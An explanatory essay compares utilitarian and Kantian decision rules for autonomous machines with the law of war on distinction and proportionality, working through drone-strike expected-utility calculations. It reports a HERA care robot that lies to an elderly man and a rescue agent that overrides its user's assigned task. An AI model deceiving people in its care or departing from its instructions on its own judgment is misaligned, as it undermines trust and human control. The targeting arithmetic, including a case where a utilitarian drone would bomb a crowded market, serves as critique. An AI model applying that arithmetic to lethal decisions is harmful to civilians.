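# Utilitarian and Kantian Decision Rules for Autonomous Machines and Their Fit with Military Targeting

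## The two moral theories, the two targeting rules and the machines

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose behaviour meets moral standards. Much of the work involves turning a moral theory into a decision rule, a procedure that takes a description of a situation and identifies the actions that are permitted, required or best. Researchers have drawn mostly on utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results for everyone affected, and on duty-based ethics, whose central figure is the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. Either tradition is hard to apply to military targeting, because the law of war already limits whom an attacker may target and how much harm to civilians an attack may cause.

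Suppose an armed drone is patrolling a supply road in a war between two states. Its camera finds a lorry of a type the enemy army uses to carry ammunition. The lorry has stopped beside a market. Two men sit in the cab, and about a dozen people stand close enough for a missile to kill them. The drone can fire now, follow the lorry until it leaves the market, use a smaller weapon, or fly on.

A decision rule for this drone requires information about what the lorry is carrying and for whom, who the men in the cab are, how many bystanders a strike would probably kill, and how losing the lorry would affect the enemy's operations. Sensors and intelligence reports supply these facts, though not always accurately. The rule determines how to combine them. It might allow a dozen deaths if the lorry is valuable enough, or it might forbid firing because of some fact about the scene, whatever the lorry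 is worth. Moral theories differ on this, and the law sets a separate standard.

### The theories

Act utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone affected. For example, a woman might promise to repay a rich friend on Friday, then meet a neighbour that day who cannot afford his medicine. On this view, the promise has no weight of its own. She should weigh what the money would do for the neighbour against the friend's annoyance and his loss of trust in her, and she will probably find that the neighbour should have the money.

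Rule utilitarianism is the view that the right action follows the rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences. If borrowers repaid only when they could think of no better use for the money, few people would lend, and those who need loans would suffer. So she repays her friend, even if the neighbour would have gained more this Friday. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of programs that apply ethical theories, describes this as the kind of case where act and rule utilitarianism give different answers. Nearly all the utilitarian programs in the survey use the act version.

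Kant's theory starts from the categorical imperative, his supreme moral principle, which binds agents regardless of what they want. "Repay your debts if you hope to borrow again" is not categorical, because it binds only people who hope to borrow again. Kant stated the principle in several ways, and *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes the two that programmers have used.

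Under the universal-law formula, an agent may act only on a maxim that the agent could will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on, including the action and its purpose. In Kant's example, a borrower's maxim is to get money by promising repayment with no intention of repaying. If everyone acted on this maxim, nobody would believe such promises, and nobody could get money by making them. The borrower therefore could not will everyone to follow the maxim, so acting on it is wrong.

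The humanity formula requires an agent to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. The word "merely" leaves room for ordinary cases such as a passenger using a bus driver as a means of getting to work, since the driver took the job knowing what it involves. The lying borrower, however, gives the lender no chance to agree to a loan that will not be repaid.

Both formulas yield deontic constraints, which are rules that forbid or require an action regardless of the consequences. For example, an examiner may be forbidden to raise a failing mark even if doing so would give the student a career and nobody else would notice. Such constraints also come from professional codes and statutes, and a programmer can encode one without holding any view about Kant.

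For the same reason, finding rules in a program does not show which theory lies behind it. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), a critique of a benchmark that tests language models on moral theories, argues that the theories differ in what they treat as fundamental. Utilitarians have rules too, and justify them by their results. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that a rule-utilitarian machine and a Kantian one could run on exactly the same list of rules. The usual difference between them would be how much weight each theory gives to the agent's state of mind. In their example, John tries to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work, but he is mistaken about the route and accidentally tells her the truth. A Kantian judges that he acted wrongly, while a consequentialist, who looks at outcomes, finds little wrong. Anyone who wants a Kantian drone therefore has to say what would count as the drone's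 intention.

### Whom an attacker may target

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Lawyers usually call this requirement distinction, though writers on ethics often call it discrimination. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians as such. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be directed at one.

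Article 43 defines combatants as the members of a party's armed forces other than medical personnel and chaplains, and gives them the right to take a direct part in the fighting. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few related categories, such as inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. No one may attack a combatant who is surrendering or is defenceless because of wounds.

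Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. Because the second condition depends on current circumstances, a list of target types drawn up before a mission is not enough to establish whether an object qualifies. If there is doubt about whether an object with a normal civilian use, such as a house, school or place of worship, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

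Under Article 51, civilians enjoy protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Protection is the default, and participation suspends it only while it lasts. The treaty does not define direct participation. The fullest attempt to do so is the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which sets out the legal position of the International Committee of the Red Cross and does not bind states. On its reading, a specific act counts only if it passes three tests together:

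- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- The harm follows in one causal step, either from the act or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

A lookout at an ambush is directly participating in hostilities, but a worker in an arms factory is not, nor is someone who cooks for the troops, however close the kitchen is to the front. The ICRC counts planting a roadside bomb as direct participation, but not assembling one in a workshop. For civil wars, it adds a separate category for members of armed groups whose continuous function is to fight, who are not civilians for as long as they hold that function.

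One of the guidance's examples closely matches the drone's lorry. A civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, and an attacker may target him. A civilian who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port is not taking a direct part. His lorry is still a military objective, but he remains a protected person, and the attacker must count his probable death as civilian harm. The two lorries look alike from the air. The drivers' status depends on where they are going and what will happen to the cargo there, and a camera may not show either.

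### How much harm to bystanders

If the lorry is a military objective, the attack must still satisfy the rule of proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 uses the same formula to impose a duty on the people who plan or decide on attacks. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike that goes unforeseeably wrong does not break the rule merely because the toll was high.

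According to *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018), a study by the London policy institute Chatham House, nobody has disputed that the rule binds all states as customary law, including those outside the treaty, though it is less clear that the customary rule matches the treaty's wording exactly. In the study's account, harm counts only if it is incidental to an attack on a military objective, since deliberately attacking civilians is unlawful whatever the military advantage. Driving people from their homes is not a listed harm, and other rules deal with it. The advantage must be military, so political gains, economic gains and lower morale among the enemy's population do not count. Speculative gains do not count either, and less likely gains get less weight.

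It is harder to decide how much to include in "the attack". States have insisted that the relevant advantage is that of the attack considered as a whole. Chatham House illustrates this with Operation Fortitude, the deception campaign of 1944, in which the Allies struck around the Pas de Calais to draw German attention away from Normandy. Those strikes achieved little on their own but contributed a great deal to the landings. Chatham House insists that anyone who counts the advantage across a wider operation must also count the civilian harm across that operation. Destroying one ammunition lorry may likewise matter little unless other strikes stop the rest of the convoy, so a drone that has information only about its own target cannot work out how much military advantage its strike would bring.

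The Protocol does not define "excessive" or give a ratio or maximum number of deaths. Civilian harm is judged against the expected military advantage, so three civilian deaths might be lawful if the lorry is supplying guns that are firing on a town and unlawful if it is carrying spare tents. Chatham House acknowledges that the rule leaves a margin of judgment to the people deciding. The statute of the International Criminal Court allows more room still, because it makes launching a disproportionate attack a war crime only if the attacker knew that the harm would be "clearly" excessive.

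Article 57 also requires precautions, even for an attack that would pass the proportionality test. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. So if the drone can follow the lorry out of the market and strike on an empty stretch of road without any real disadvantage, firing now is unlawful even if a dozen deaths would not have been excessive.

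The proportionality rule as written counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects, so this calculation leaves out the two people in the cab if they are enemy soldiers. An act utilitarian would have to include them, because act utilitarianism counts everyone affected.

The wording leaves out even enemy fighters whom nobody may attack directly, such as the wounded. *Collateral Damage and the Enemy*, by Sari and Tinkler, begins with a question that arose in real targeting work. An air strike has killed or disabled every member of an enemy group but one, who is now firing a heavy machine gun from among his wounded comrades. A commander considering a second strike must decide whether harm to the wounded men counts. The 2016 edition of the United States Department of Defense's law of war manual states that it generally does not, on the ground that such personnel accepted the risk of being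 near military operations. Sari and Tinkler find that position puzzling, because the same manual requires precautions to reduce the risk to the wounded. They argue that the principle of military necessity and the duty to respect and protect the wounded together require an attacker to justify such harm by the military benefit. The point is unsettled, so a programmer who encodes proportionality has to take a side.

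### Machines that decide and machines that advise

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. If the drone in the example is autonomous, nobody approves the shot at the lorry. People have to make any judgment the law requires about the market beforehand, when they choose where and when to send the drone and what rule to give it.

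Advisory software may contain the same rule but leave the decision to a person. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe support that ranges from summarising the available data, through interpreting it and listing possible actions, to preselecting the action that the system rates best. Preselection comes close to autonomy in practice if the operator has only seconds to respond, though the operator can still refuse or may know something missing from the software's data, for example that Thursday is market day. About 15 per cent of the papers in the survey describe systems that only judge a situation and leave the action to a human.

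Giving machines explicit moral rules became a research field in the 2000s. In 2004 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and a colleague presented two small programs. Jeremy applied Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism, and W.D. applied the British philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, date the field's rapid expansion from a 2006 workshop on machine ethics. The same year the philosopher James Moor distinguished machines that behave acceptably because of how engineers built them, such as a cash machine that pays out the right sum, from "explicit ethical agents", which represent moral principles and reason with them. A drone with a decision rule for attacks belongs to the explicit kind. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* separates the question of which standards to build in from the wider question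 of whether people should delegate some moral decisions to machines at all. For weapons, the wider question includes the objection that killing by machine violates human dignity.

Engineers can give a machine a moral standard by writing the theory or the law as explicit rules, or by having the machine learn from examples. Explicit rules make its behaviour predictable but may lose some of the original meaning. For the drone, learning from examples might mean training a model on thousands of past strike proposals that military lawyers had marked lawful or unlawful. Nobody then has to define "excessive", but Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that such a system may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its training data. Many designs combine the two methods.

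Their survey remains the standard picture of the field in 2020. It covers 49 papers describing 48 machines and leaves out purely theoretical work. The group of ethicists and computer scientists behind it was partly funded by the Swiss defence ministry's centre for drones and robotics. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each paper by type of moral theory. The review by Vishwanath and colleagues gives a newer count of work published before January 2024, but only for reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

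| Type of theory | Tolmeijer and colleagues, all methods | Vishwanath and colleagues, reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological (duty-based) | 15 | 12 |
| Consequentialist | 9 | 11 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 | 4 |
| Particularist (case by case, no general principles) | 2 | no such category |
| Hybrid of two or more | 12 | no such category |
| Configurable by the user | 4 | no such category |
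| Values taken from human experts | no such category | 13 |
| Ambiguous or unspecified | 8 | 5 |

The 2020 column adds up to 50 because the paper on Jeremy and W.D. appears twice. The newer column is rougher. Most of the papers behind it did not state their ethical theory, and the reviewers classed work without explicit rules or norms as consequentialist by default. They also give their total number of papers as 62 in one place and 48 in another. They counted a system as deontological if its designers had codified norms and then trained it to maximise a reward. This uses the term loosely, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a norm that enters the reward as a finite penalty, whereas a deontic constraint holds whatever the gain.

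Duty-based programs outnumber consequentialist ones in both columns, but a duty-based program need not be Kantian. W.D. follows Ross, and another of the fifteen in the 2020 survey draws on a professional code for engineers. Zhong and colleagues, who surveyed a representative sample rather than every work, list four works that model the categorical imperative, seven that model act utilitarianism and one that models rule utilitarianism. None of the four Kantian works is among the fifteen. One of them, a 2017 system by Fiona Berreby and colleagues, encodes both Kantian and utilitarian principles, and the 2020 survey classifies it as a hybrid. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in research on aligning AI with human values. Most of the duty-based papers it covers are theoretical analyses, not working systems.

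Military systems are rarer still. Tolmeijer and colleagues mark only two of their entries as military. One is Ronald Arkin's work on an ethical governor, a software component that checks a proposed lethal action and blocks it if it breaks encoded rules. They class it as a hybrid in which duties take precedence over consequences. The other, a 2016 system by Reed and colleagues, evaluates actions against the laws of armed conflict and just war theory, and its designers tested it against the opinions of experts and lay people. Arkin's evaluation consisted of example scenarios. More than half of the papers in the survey likewise had an informal evaluation or none, and the field had no shared benchmark for checking whether a machine's answers were right.

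## How a utilitarian machine chooses an action

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005), a design for a household robot, describes the usual procedure for an act-utilitarian machine. The machine identifies its situation and lists its possible actions. For each action, it predicts the consequences for every person affected and gives each consequence a number, or utility, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. It then adds up the numbers for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

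Machines rarely have enough information to be certain what an action will lead to. Designers therefore weight each possible outcome by its probability, which gives the action's expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × [*u*₁(*o*) + *u*₂(*o*) + … + *u*ₙ(*o*)]

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the machine takes action *a*, and *u*₁(*o*) is the value of that outcome for the first of the *n* people affected. The sign Σ means that the machine does this multiplication for every possible outcome and adds the results.

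Suppose a program decides whether a bus should wait for a late train. Waiting has a 70 per cent chance of helping ten passengers, who would each gain 3 units of utility, but the twenty people already aboard would certainly lose 1 unit each. The expected utility of waiting is 0.7 × 30 − 20 = 1. If leaving on time scores 0, the bus should wait.

### Adding up pleasure with Jeremy

Jeremy, the 2004 program named after Bentham, treats pleasure as the only good. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it works. The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then rates how pleasant the result would be for that person and how likely it is. The user repeats this for every person and every action. Jeremy converts the five ratings, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three levels of likelihood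 into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies each rating by its likelihood, adds up the products for each action and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it displays them all as equally right.

For example, a woman who has made no promises for Saturday might be choosing between taking her nephew to the zoo and helping a neighbour move house.

| Person | Zoo | Helping the neighbour |
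|---|---|---|
| Nephew | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Neighbour | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| The woman | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Total | 1.6 | −0.3 |

Jeremy would recommend the zoo, but these figures leave out how long each feeling lasts. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) describes Jeremy as multiplying intensity, duration and probability, whereas the 2006 account mentions only pleasure and likelihood. Duration can change the recommendation. If the neighbour's relief or discomfort would last four days and everyone else's feelings one day, the zoo scores 1.6 − 3.2 + 0.8 = −0.8, and helping scores −0.5 + 4.0 − 0.8 = 2.7.

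Bentham's own list also included propinquity (how soon the pleasure comes), fecundity (whether it leads to more pleasure) and purity (whether pain follows it), according to Lander University's summary of his calculus. Jeremy's users can take these into account only by adjusting their ratings.

### Robots that predict consequences

Jeremy's users make all the predictions, but a robot that acts by itself has to predict outcomes too. Cloos designed Utilibot to do this, but did not build it. One network of probabilities would represent the health of the person in the house, using vital signs from a wearable monitor. Another would represent hazards such as wet floors and carbon monoxide. A third component would add the robot's possible actions and their utilities, from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal vital signs, and a planner would look for the best sequence of actions. For example, the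 robot might mop the kitchen when its user is least likely to walk through, because it has linked wet floors with falls. The first version would monitor only one person, and the calculation would not include a second person until version 3.0, so the early Utilibot would not need to add up different people's welfare.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a system and tested it with small wheeled robots. Every half second, a simulator predicted the results of about 30 possible actions for one robot, looking ten seconds ahead. In the paper's example of how actions are scored, a robot and a person are near a hole in the ground, and danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still, it scores 0, but the person falls in and scores 10. If it moves into the person's path, they collide at low speed and both score 4. The robot's rule is to look after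 itself if its choice makes no difference to the person, and otherwise to take the action least dangerous for the person. It therefore chooses the collision. In the trials, a second robot stood in for the person, and the first robot headed it off every time.

With one person at risk, this rule gives the same answer as a utilitarian sum that leaves out the robot. With two people at risk, someone has to specify how to combine the dangers. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that the team deliberately left this out, partly because he thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide it. The team ran the two-person case 33 times. The robot saved one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. It kept starting towards one and then turning towards the other. Adding up the dangers would not have solved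 this, because the two rescues were equally good. The robot needed a way to commit to one rescue, or to count the time lost by switching.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA, a software library with an explicit utilitarian principle. A programmer describes a situation as a network of actions and consequences and gives each a whole-number utility. An action is permissible if no alternative has a higher total utility. The paper applies this principle to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The single death scores −1 and the five deaths score −5, while the survival of those people scores +1 and +5. Diverting the trolley therefore scores −1 + 5 = 4 and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4, so HERA permits only diverting it.

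Under the same principle, a care robot should lie to an elderly man, Mr Smith, by saying that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. His false belief counts as −1 and his better health as 5. Consequences in HERA are either true or false, so the principle as defined does not use probabilities. Another limit, noted in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), is that people must build the causal network in advance and the robot cannot revise it when circumstances change. HERA also includes a Kantian principle, which is based on the humanity formula and set out in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018).

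A utilitarian rule may also lead a machine to depart from its instructions. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a simulated rescue agent that looks for other victims while carrying out the task its user assigned. The agent interrupts that task to pick up another victim if doing so would raise total utility.

### The case for adding up

Supporters of the utilitarian rule value it because it always gives an answer. The machine can compare any two totals, so it can rank every option for which it has numbers, even in a situation nobody foresaw. A list of duties, by contrast, may require someone both to keep a promise and to help a stranger, without settling what to do when they cannot do both. The utilitarian rule also handles uncertainty without a separate procedure, since an unlikely harm counts for less. And it treats people equally, because a loss of a given size has the same weight whoever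 suffers it.

Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same data, because it would calculate where people estimate, need not favour its friends, and could consider every option. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a stronger version of this argument, that a machine's calculation of utility is more reliable than human moral arithmetic could ever be. That is plausible for the arithmetic, but the program Jeremy does its arithmetic in a few lines of code, and nearly all the difficulty is in getting the data.

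Anderson and colleagues gave up utilitarianism for their later programs. They accepted that it was consistent and complete and could be made practical, but objected that it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They turned to Ross's list of duties, but still considered how intensely, for how long and for how many people an action satisfies or violates a duty. A committed utilitarian would reply that a common intuition can be wrong, but a designer still has to decide whether to build a machine that would kill the one person.

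### Where the numbers come from

HERA's designers acknowledge that their utilitarian principle presupposes a theory of what is good, and utilitarians disagree about which theory is right. Hedonists count pleasure and pain, while preference utilitarians count whether people get what they want. If an old man wants to stay in his own house but would be happier in a care home, a care robot would favor the move under the first theory and oppose it under the second. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* adds that anyone who counts preferences must decide which beings' preferences matter and how to compare the strength of those preferences.

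One response is to let the robot's users set the values, as *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) does with its utilitarian-inspired formula. This may suit a household robot, whose users bear many of the consequences, but it works less well when an action mainly affects people who had no say in the values.

Cloos wanted to avoid arbitrary values by using medical facts, such as what a healthy blood pressure is, but medicine does not establish how much worse one condition is than another. His example scores a body temperature of 104°F at −800 and a fatal one at −1,000. If a later Utilibot added up these scores for several people, two high fevers would count as worse than one death. Jeremy's scale has a similar problem. Its worst rating is −2 and its lowest likelihood is 0.2, so a small risk of being killed scores −0.4.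 Someone else's very likely mild pleasure scores 0.8 and would outweigh it. To correct either scale, a designer must make a moral judgement about how much worse death is than the other outcomes.

Designers who train a machine with numerical rewards face the same choice, whether or not they call themselves utilitarians. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) observes that rewarding a machine for the outcomes of its actions fits naturally with consequentialism. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, objects that such methods make the controversial assumption that it makes sense to add up ethical rewards.

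### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Adding utilities requires a common unit. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that try to find one by learning from people's choices. Choices are good evidence of what each person prefers, but they do not determine the size of the unit. Suppose Ann gains 10 if the heating is on and Ben gains 6 if it is off. Total utility is higher with the heating on. If all of Ben's numbers were doubled, he would still make the same choices, because his options would keep their order and relative spacing, but the total would be higher with the heating off.

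If a designer scores each person's outcomes from 0 for their worst available outcome to 1 for their best, a man who might lose a leg has no more influence on the choice than one who might miss lunch. Similar harms are easier to compare. HERA's trolley example counts every death as −1, which gives each life equal weight but provides no way to work out how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

Even with an agreed unit, a sum does not reflect how gains and losses are distributed. Philosophers imagine a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that the total is highest when everyone else gives up everything for it. A cap such as Utilibot's +1,000 would limit how much one being's gains could add to the total. Goodall gives a more realistic case, in which a self-driving car must hit one of two motorcyclists. If the car minimises the cost of damage, it will hit the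 one wearing a helmet, who is less likely to suffer an expensive brain injury. This policy would consistently favour riders without helmets over those who took precautions. A utilitarian can reply that the policy would also discourage people from wearing helmets, and that the sum should include this harm. But the car would then have to predict how its behaviour would affect riders over several years.

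### How far ahead to predict

In principle, act utilitarianism counts every consequence, however remote. *Bounded Morality* (2026) models what a machine with limited computing power can do instead. It adds up total welfare at successive moments:

*U*(0) + γ*U*(1) + γ²*U*(2) + … + γᴴ*U*(*H*)

The calculation stops at a horizon *H*, and a discount factor γ below 1 gives later moments less weight. With γ = 0.9, a harm ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of the same harm now. Discounting may be a reasonable way to allow for unreliable forecasts. If the forecast is reliable, however, discounting gives less weight to a person who suffers later than to one who suffers now, which conflicts with the utilitarian principle of counting everyone equally.

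The amount of computation also depends on how far ahead the machine looks. Looking ten steps ahead with 30 options at each step produces about 590 trillion possible sequences. *Bounded Morality* concludes that a utilitarian strategy of representing many people is efficient when their interactions are weak, but requires much more computation when long chains of effects dominate. Winfield's robot kept the computation manageable by looking only ten seconds ahead in a small arena.

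Cloos distinguishes a standard of right action from a method of choosing an action, in answer to the objection that nobody can know or calculate all the consequences. Utilitarianism defines the best action, and a machine may use any practical method to look for it. This is a sound defence of the theory, since a doctor can likewise aim at a patient's health without being able to predict everything a drug will do. But it does not show how often a machine's method will find the best action. A designer needs that evidence, and Cloos offered none for Utilibot because it was still a proposal.

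### Consequences that no program can compute

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that more data and faster computers cannot always enable a machine to determine the right action. In their version of the trolley problem, an engineer with a criminal past has written software to control a railway switch. The software may contain a hidden instruction that sends a trolley into a group of workers in response to a particular input. A robot has the complete code and must keep the engineer in custody if the software is malicious and release her if it is not. The code determines which action is right, but no program can work out the answer for every piece of software the engineer might have written.

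The proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether any program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program called Checker could always do this. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which takes a program as input and uses Checker to predict whether that program will stop when run on its own code. If Checker predicts that it will stop, Contrary runs for ever. Otherwise, Contrary stops. When Contrary runs on its own code, Checker's prediction is wrong either way, so Checker cannot exist.

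Englert and colleagues connect this to the switch. For any program, the engineer could write switch software that simulates it for as many steps as the input has characters and misdirects the trolley if the simulated program has stopped by then. The switch software always finishes quickly, but an input that triggers the disaster exists if and only if the simulated program eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise malicious switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In the military version, drones inspect the autopilots of suspicious vehicles, with orders to use deadly force only if the code is malicious.

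The result rules out a perfect checker for all possible software, but a machine may still get nearly every real case right. Englert and colleagues concede that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and that a "typical" case is hard to define. Real switches also have limits that the proof leaves out. If a switch accepts only messages up to a certain length, and its software always finishes within a known time, a program could in principle test every message, though there may be far too many to test in practice.

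A non-utilitarian rule that forbids detaining innocent people, whatever the consequences, faces the same difficulty because it depends on the same fact about the code. An expected-utility machine could at least act on a rough probability, based on experience with similar software, though it would sometimes be wrong. For systems that can kill, Englert and colleagues recommend requiring the manufacturer to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. A program can always finish checking a given proof. Some harmless software would fail this requirement because its makers could not supply a proof, and the specification would still have to describe the right behaviour.

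## Utilitarian rules for choosing targets and limiting civilian harm

The rule of proportionality requires an attacker to compare a gain with a loss, as a utilitarian machine does. Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), argues that the legal rule "simply is a utilitarian principle". On this view, nobody needs to defend utilitarianism before building it into a weapon, because states have already accepted it in treaties. Programmers can adapt Bentham's method for adding up pleasures and pains by replacing pleasure with military gain and pain with harm.

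Winter's practical reason is that soldiers can use their judgment to apply a vague word like "excessive", but a machine can only apply judgments that people have already made. Germany's expert commission on self-driving cars avoided the hardest part of this problem by leaving choices between one life and another to the driver, though it let manufacturers program cars to reduce the number of injuries. A weapon may be unable to hand the decision back to a person, either because there is no time or because the enemy is jamming its radio link.

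### Bentham's method applied to an attack

Gain means military advantage, which usually excludes political benefits. But Winter notes that the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found an Ethiopian attack on a power station proportionate partly because it was meant to press Eritrea into a ceasefire. The treaty does not settle whether injury includes illness from the smoke of burning buildings, or the trauma of people who see the aftermath. By default, Winter includes every gain and harm, since leaving some out would distort the result.

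The designer must then decide whether to measure the gain from one strike or from the whole operation. The gain from destroying a tank might be the lives the tank would have taken, or a share in the capture of the base it defends. Winter prefers to measure the gain from the whole operation, provided the attacker also counts the harm across the operation, a condition Chatham House shares. He would include long-term effects on civilians' health in that harm, and calls states' reluctance to count harm this widely "perverse".

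Without this condition, a machine could approve strikes that kill far more people than they save. Suppose an operation consists of ten strikes that together save 50 soldiers, and each strike kills 3 civilians, for a total of 30. If a machine compared the gain from the whole operation with the harm from each strike separately, it would approve even strikes that each killed 49 civilians, and the ten strikes could then kill 490.

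Finally, the machine needs a common unit. Winter adopts a proposal by Michael Newton and Larry May to express military advantage, where possible, as lives saved. The machine can then compare lives with lives, but it still needs a way to compare a death with a dozen serious injuries. The injuries are worse if each counts as a tenth of a death, but not if each counts as a twentieth. Winter suggests using Bentham's measures, such as intensity, duration and certainty, as a framework for setting these values. People would choose the numbers before the machine was deployed, and he points out that governments already do something similar. In 2016 the United States Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 9.6 million dollars.

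Winter expects a committee of lawyers, officers and ethicists working in peacetime to choose more carefully than a frightened soldier. States could also publish their numbers, or agree to give civilian harm extra weight. *Double Elevation*, an article on the law of war and artificial intelligence, argues instead that this law should remain "irreducible to algorithm" and depend on judgment in the situation. Even if Winter is right that the calculation is possible, it may not be the one the law requires.

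### Where the law and the sum disagree

Suppose an enemy mortar crew of four will kill six soldiers unless someone stops it. A drone's missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the mortar and killing the crew. It would also kill three civilians in the house next door, whether or not it hit the mortar. On average, the strike would save 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 soldiers and kill 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 enemy combatants.

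| Expected result | Everyone counts | Enemy combatants left out |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers saved | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Civilians killed | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Enemy combatants killed | −3.2 | not counted |
| Total | −1.4 | +1.8 |

If holding fire scores 0, an act-utilitarian drone holds fire because it counts all harm, but a drone that counts only the harms listed in the proportionality rule fires. Winter's article supports both decisions, because he wants to include all harm but takes his list of harms from a treaty provision that mentions only civilians.

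A utilitarian could still favour the strike by counting the later deaths it would prevent. If the crew would go on to kill two more people elsewhere, the strike would save another 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 lives, and the first total would rise to +0.2. But a utilitarian would have to make this argument for each target, whereas the law allows an attack on enemy combatants without any estimate of how many people they would otherwise kill.

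In a 1980 talk at the United States Military Academy, printed in Rains and McRee (1980), *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium*, Richard Brandt, a leading rule utilitarian, argued that enemy soldiers have as much right to life as American ones and usually had no part in the decisions that led to the war. He concluded that an army should kill as few of them as it can while still bringing their government to reasonable negotiations.

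The word "excessive" creates a second difference. Winter's test fails an attack as soon as the harm is greater than the gain. If five civilians were in the house, the drone could not fire, because 5 is more than 4.8. But harm can be greater than a gain without being excessive in relation to it. Written as a formula, the legal test would look more like this:

*C* ≤ *k* × *G*

Here *C* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *G* is the expected number of lives saved, and *k* is the number of civilian deaths the rule allows for each life saved. In Winter's test, *k* is 1. To save 4.8 soldiers, the drone could kill up to 9.6 civilians if *k* were 2, and up to 2.4 if *k* were 0.5. An army that sets a casualty limit chooses *k* as a matter of policy.

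Proportionality also only rules attacks out, whereas act utilitarianism picks the best action available. Suppose the drone also carries a smaller missile with a 60 per cent chance of destroying the mortar, which would kill only one civilian. On average, it would save 3.6 soldiers and kill 2.4 enemy combatants, for a total of +0.2 if everyone counts and +2.6 if enemy combatants do not. Either way, the utilitarian drone must use the smaller missile. Both missiles might pass the proportionality rule, but the separate duty to minimise civilian harm favours the smaller one.

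So proportionality weighs consequences, but it is not act utilitarianism. Non-utilitarians weigh consequences too. *Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian* (Barnes, 2009) quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka as saying that just war theory would not be credible if it ignored consequences.

### When the sum favours killing civilians

An attacker applies the proportionality rule only after establishing that the target is a military objective. Act utilitarianism has no such preliminary step. Suppose an army is besieging a town, and storming it would kill 200 people. A drone could instead bomb a crowded market, killing 50 civilians, in the hope that the garrison would surrender. If *p* is the chance of surrender, the expected death toll from bombing is 50 + (1 − *p*) × 200, which is below 200 whenever *p* is above 25 per cent. At 60 per cent, bombing the market saves 70 lives on average,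 so an act-utilitarian drone would be obliged to do it if it had no better option. The calculation includes the 50 deaths, but not the fact that the victims are civilians or that the drone would be killing them deliberately.

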